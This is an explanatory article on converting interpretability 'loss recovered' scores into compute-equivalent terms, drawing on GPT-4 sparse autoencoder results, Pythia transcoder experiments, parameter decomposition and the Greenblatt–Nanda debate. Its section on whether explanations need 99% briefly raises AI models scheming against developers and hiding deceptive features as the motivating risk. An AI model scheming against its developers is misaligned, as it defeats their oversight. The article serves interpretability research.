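Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. As developers increase it, loss falls in a fairly predictable way towards a floor, the irreducible loss, which exists because nobody could predict text perfectly. The reducible loss, R, is the part above the floor, and it roughly follows a power law:

R = k × C^(−a)

Here C is compute, k is a constant, and a determines how quickly the loss falls. Suppose that scrubbing a model raises its reducible loss from R to R′. If ordinary training reaches R′ with compute C′, then R′ = k × C′^(−a). Dividing this by the first equation removes k:

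R′/R = (C′/C)^(−a)

C′/C = (R′/R)^(−1/a)

The last line gives the compute-equivalent loss, the share of the original compute that would produce a model as good as the scrubbed one.

Suppose R is 1 nat, a is 0.05, and the baseline loss is 5 nats above the model's. A hypothesis that recovers 99% of the loss leaves 1% of 5 nats, or 0.05 nats, unexplained. R′/R is therefore 1.05, and 1.05^(−20) is about 0.38.

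| Loss recovered | Unexplained (nats) | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 91% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 38% |
| 98% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.03% |

The percentages fall so fast because extra compute reduces the loss so little. With these values, halving the compute raises the reducible loss by only 3.5%, so an extra 0.5 nats corresponds to nearly 12 halvings.

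### How sensitive is the conversion?

Both a and the irreducible loss are estimates, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose the model's total loss is 2 nats. If the irreducible loss is 1 nat, R is 1, as above. If it is 1.5 nats, R is only 0.5, and if we assume there is no irreducible loss at all, R is 2. The baseline is still 5 nats above the model in each row:

| a | R (nats) | 99% recovered | 98% recovered | 90% recovered |
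|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 38% | 15% | 0.03% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 61% | 39% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 61% | 38% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 15% | 2.6% | 0.0001% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 39% | 16% | 0.1% |

The first and last rows nearly agree for small remainders, although a and R both differ by a factor of two. For a small increase in loss,

C′/C ≈ exp(−increase in loss / (a × R))

so what matters is the product of a and R, which is the slope of loss against the logarithm of compute. Researchers can measure that slope directly from models slightly weaker than the one they are studying. Two curves fitted to the same models should have similar slopes there, even if one has a higher irreducible loss and a larger a. For large remainders, the curves have to extend much further, and the estimates separate. A claim that 98% recovered is worth about 15% of the compute could therefore be reasonably solid, while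 the figure of 0.03% for 90% is little more than an indication that the number is tiny.

The table also shows why the same percentage can mean different things in weak and strong models. As a model improves, R shrinks, so a fixed increase in loss undoes a larger share of its training.

### OpenAI's measurement on GPT-4

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 2024) reported that passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features gave performance equivalent to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

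Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the residual stream about five sixths of the way through GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured the next-token loss. They estimated that a language model could reach a similar loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This comparison requires a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which OpenAI had.

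The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% on the usual scale, where the baseline is the loss after setting the residual stream to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because that baseline is so easy to beat. The illustrative values above would convert 98.2% into about 18% of the compute, so they are in the right range for GPT-4, though many other combinations would fit equally well.

The 10% figure also overstates how much is understood. It counts every feature, including the many that nobody can interpret, and all the computation before and after the replaced layer. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-2 small by replacing the features' real activations with predictions from simple explanations based on token patterns. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token, but most of what the autoencoder had preserved was still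 unexplained.

They used passages of only 64 tokens throughout, and they acknowledge that this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### Later measurements on small models

Few researchers report compute-equivalent loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, still measures loss recovered from a zero-ablation baseline. But at least two later measurements compare an altered model with earlier stages of its own training, which avoids having to fit a power law.

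In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced a single MLP layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, and the loss rose to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. When they instead replaced the residual stream at the same layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10%. These are rough estimates because the checkpoints' loss on the test prompts did not fall steadily during training.

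Another language model then predicted each transcoder feature's activation from a one-sentence description and the surrounding text. With predicted activations for all the features, Pythia performed like a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP layer's output to zero gave a similar result, so the descriptions contributed almost nothing. The score came from the rest of the model, which was still intact.

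One reason for the failure is that the transcoder had 32,768 features, of which only 32 were active at a time. A predictor that correctly rejected 99% of the inactive features would still turn on more than 300 by mistake. The actual predictor rejected only about 80%, so Paulo and Belrose had to rescale its predictions, which removed many false activations but also some correct ones.

Researchers therefore need to compare a compute-equivalent score with the result of simple deletion, as in the tests of attention programs. Scores for single layers also can't describe the whole model. If replacing one layer adds 0.05 nats of loss and the damage is additive, replacing ten adds 0.5 nats. In the earlier illustration, that lowers the equivalent compute from 38% to 0.03%.

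In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, then split all its weight matrices except the embeddings into simple pieces that sum approximately to the original weights. About 10,000 of these pieces were in use. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, and on average only 205 pieces have any importance for a given token.

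The table shows the results of running the model on these pieces alone. For comparison, it also gives the loss recovered relative to uniform guessing over the model's 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of 10.83.

| Pieces used | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
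| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The model that uses only the pieces with some importance recovers 97% of the loss but less than an eighth of the compute. That row is the closest to an ordinary circuit test because the model leaves out everything the method marks as unimportant, whereas the random weakening behind the 26.9% leaves many of those pieces partly on.

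Bushnaq and colleagues consider 8–27% a good result next to OpenAI's 10%, because they replaced nearly the whole network while OpenAI replaced only one layer's activations. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The difference in the models' sizes is probably a bigger problem, because the same increase in loss would probably leave a much stronger model with a smaller share of its compute. An increase of 0.13 nats left their small model with 27%, but in the illustration with R = 1 and a = 0.05 it would leave 9%.

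Comparing a model with its own checkpoints also tends to make the explanation look better than it is. A checkpoint taken 27% of the way through training isn't the best model that 27% of the compute could produce. Its developers could have chosen a different size and training schedule for that amount of compute, and might have reached the same loss with less compute.

### Does an explanation need to recover 99%?

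In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt converts unexplained loss into lost capability to argue for a threshold near 99%. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of the loss on web text would reduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in December 2023, to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. His baseline was a model that uses only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. He said he should double-check the numbers, so the threshold is a rough estimate.

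Greenblatt worried that dangerous abilities, such as scheming against developers, might exist only in the strongest models. An explanation that recovers 90% of the loss might then cover only what weaker and safer models also do. He accepted that it might include some of what is new in GPT-4, but no one could tell from the score.

Nanda called this "a compelling point" but doubted that anyone needs 99%. He argued that most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. He mentioned the quantization model of scaling as support, but noted that its evidence came from much smaller models.

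If Nanda is right, the score is weaker evidence in both directions. An explanation could recover only 90% of the loss and still include the crucial predictions, or recover nearly all of it and miss them. Suppose that the crucial predictions are one token in 500, and that the strong model's loss on them is 0.1 nats while a weaker model's is 3 nats. A hypothesis that lost all of this advantage would raise the average loss by 2.9/500, or about 0.006 nats. With a baseline loss 5 nats above the model's, it would still recover 99.9% of the loss, and the conversion would credit it with 89% of the compute.

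Nanda's reply therefore weakens the case for any single threshold on average loss, even one much stricter than Greenblatt's. Nanda thought that some goals, such as listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive, would require about 99.9%.

Commenters on the dialogue also disagreed about whether 99% is achievable. Rohin Shah said that with existing methods, a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover that much. He guessed that this reflects real messiness in the networks, but he wasn't convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful. John Wentworth instead expected that current methods are simply primitive, and he thought researchers should keep studying whatever is left over. By July 2025, according to an interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

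### Comparing the explanation with a smaller model

Another way to test whether an explanation covers a strong model's distinctive abilities is to choose a task on which a smaller model does much worse. Shlegeris suggested looking for explanations that would take a small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance on such tasks. The corresponding score is

share of the gap explained = (explanation − small model) / (large model − small model)

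The dialogue includes an example using APPS, a set of programming problems. Greenblatt put GPT-4's success rate on the interview-level problems at 50% and GPT-3.5's at 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% of them would cover two thirds of the gap, which he said would be impressive. It would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks, or at least can't use as well.

Performance on programming problems is a much better test of Greenblatt's concern than average loss on web text. He expected recovering it to be about as hard as recovering 98% of the loss on web text, because solving a programming problem draws on so many of the model's abilities. Shlegeris also expected attempts to fail. Nanda thought multiple-choice questions might be more promising because large models do far better on them than small ones, though he worried that the relevant factual knowledge was spread across many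 MLP layers.

Researchers could start with weaker models. Greenblatt said he would be very impressed by explanations of arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium good enough to match GPT-2 small. Some people hope that the percentage explained will rise as researchers move to larger models, but he was sceptical. In support of his view, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active features was held fixed.

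### When the conversion doesn't apply

Most circuits concern one narrow task, and a scaling law for general text can't convert loss on that task into compute. The IOI circuit's 87%, for example, has no compute equivalent under the formula above. A model may learn a task suddenly, and if its accuracy stayed at 5% for the first 40% of training and jumped to 90% by the halfway point, every score between 5% and 90% would correspond to between 40% and 50% of the compute. If small and large models do the task equally well, a remainder can't represent the difference between them.

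The solution is to test smaller models or checkpoints using the same task, prompts and measure. Arthur Conmy replied to the dialogue that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge explanations on specific narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed, but warned that preserving 80% of a model's success on a real task is usually much harder than recovering 80% of its loss on web text.

Even on general text, two models with the same loss can have different abilities. An ablation might only make a model less confident. If it lowered the probability of every correct token from 0.90 to 0.85, the loss would rise by 0.057 nats, equivalent to 33% of the compute in the illustration, but the model's top answer would never change. Another ablation could raise the loss by the same amount by destroying a few rare skills and leaving everything else intact.

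The scrubbed model may also work quite differently from the smaller model that matches its loss. GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted still has GPT-4's other layers, so it might reproduce obscure facts that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned. It might also fail at things the smaller model does easily. The 10% figure measures how much predictive performance was lost, not which parts of GPT-4's training the autoencoder captured.

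### Degrading the model to match the explanation

Vaintrob proposes a comparison that avoids switching to a different model. His "koan" is that we can interpret a network only at some level of precision. An explanation with a loss of 2.1 shouldn't have to account for every detail that helps the network reach 2.0, including passages it has memorised. He suggests degrading the network until its loss is also 2.1, then running the interpretability experiment on the degraded version.

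It matters how the network gets worse. Earlier checkpoints are an obvious choice, but Vaintrob thinks they are probably a bad one, because models often pick up less general behaviour first and learn to generalise later. He would rather keep the most general mechanisms and lose the memorised details. His method, which he calls natural degradation, has three steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and choose the higher loss to aim for.
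2. Alternate small training steps with random changes to the weights. The training steps keep the loss from rising too far, while the random changes move the weights around.
3. Stop at a random set of weights that is still close to the original and has the chosen loss.

The random changes should destroy mechanisms that reduce the loss only slightly but need a lot of precise information. A rule used on thousands of passages should last longer than a circuit that stores one quotation. Vaintrob estimates that the procedure takes an amount of compute somewhere between fine-tuning a model and retraining it.

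Adding noise to the original model could help to interpret a remainder. Suppose the original has a loss of 2.0 and the scrubbed model has a loss of 2.1. Researchers would degrade the original until its loss is also 2.1, then test the same hypothesis on the degraded version. If scrubbing now adds almost no loss, the first 0.1 nats probably came from fine details that the noise removed. If it adds another 0.1, the hypothesis is missing something more robust.

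Vaintrob applies the idea to an experiment that moves activations from one phrase to another. The original researchers concluded that a model gathers the relevant context in its early layers and only processes it in later ones. But moving the activations damages performance. If a degraded model's ordinary loss matched the loss after such a transfer, Vaintrob would take this as definitive evidence for the conclusion at that level of precision. That seems too strong, since the two models could reach the same loss by failing on different tokens. Researchers should at least check whether they make the same mistakes.

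He also suggests choosing the level of precision on a scale set by the difference between the model's loss and that of a much stronger model. This difference approximates how far the weaker model is from perfect prediction, but it is always smaller than the true reducible loss because the stronger model isn't perfect either.

Vaintrob lists several reasons why natural degradation, which is still a proposal, might not work well. Loss may be a poor measure of precision. Fine-tuning changes a model's loss unpredictably, so he recommends comparing only base models, which have not been fine-tuned. Some models could also lower their loss easily by becoming more confident, without gaining any new ability. The proposal also assumes that noise removes memorised details before general mechanisms. This assumption needs testing, ideally on a small network whose general algorithm and memorised examples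 researchers can already tell apart.
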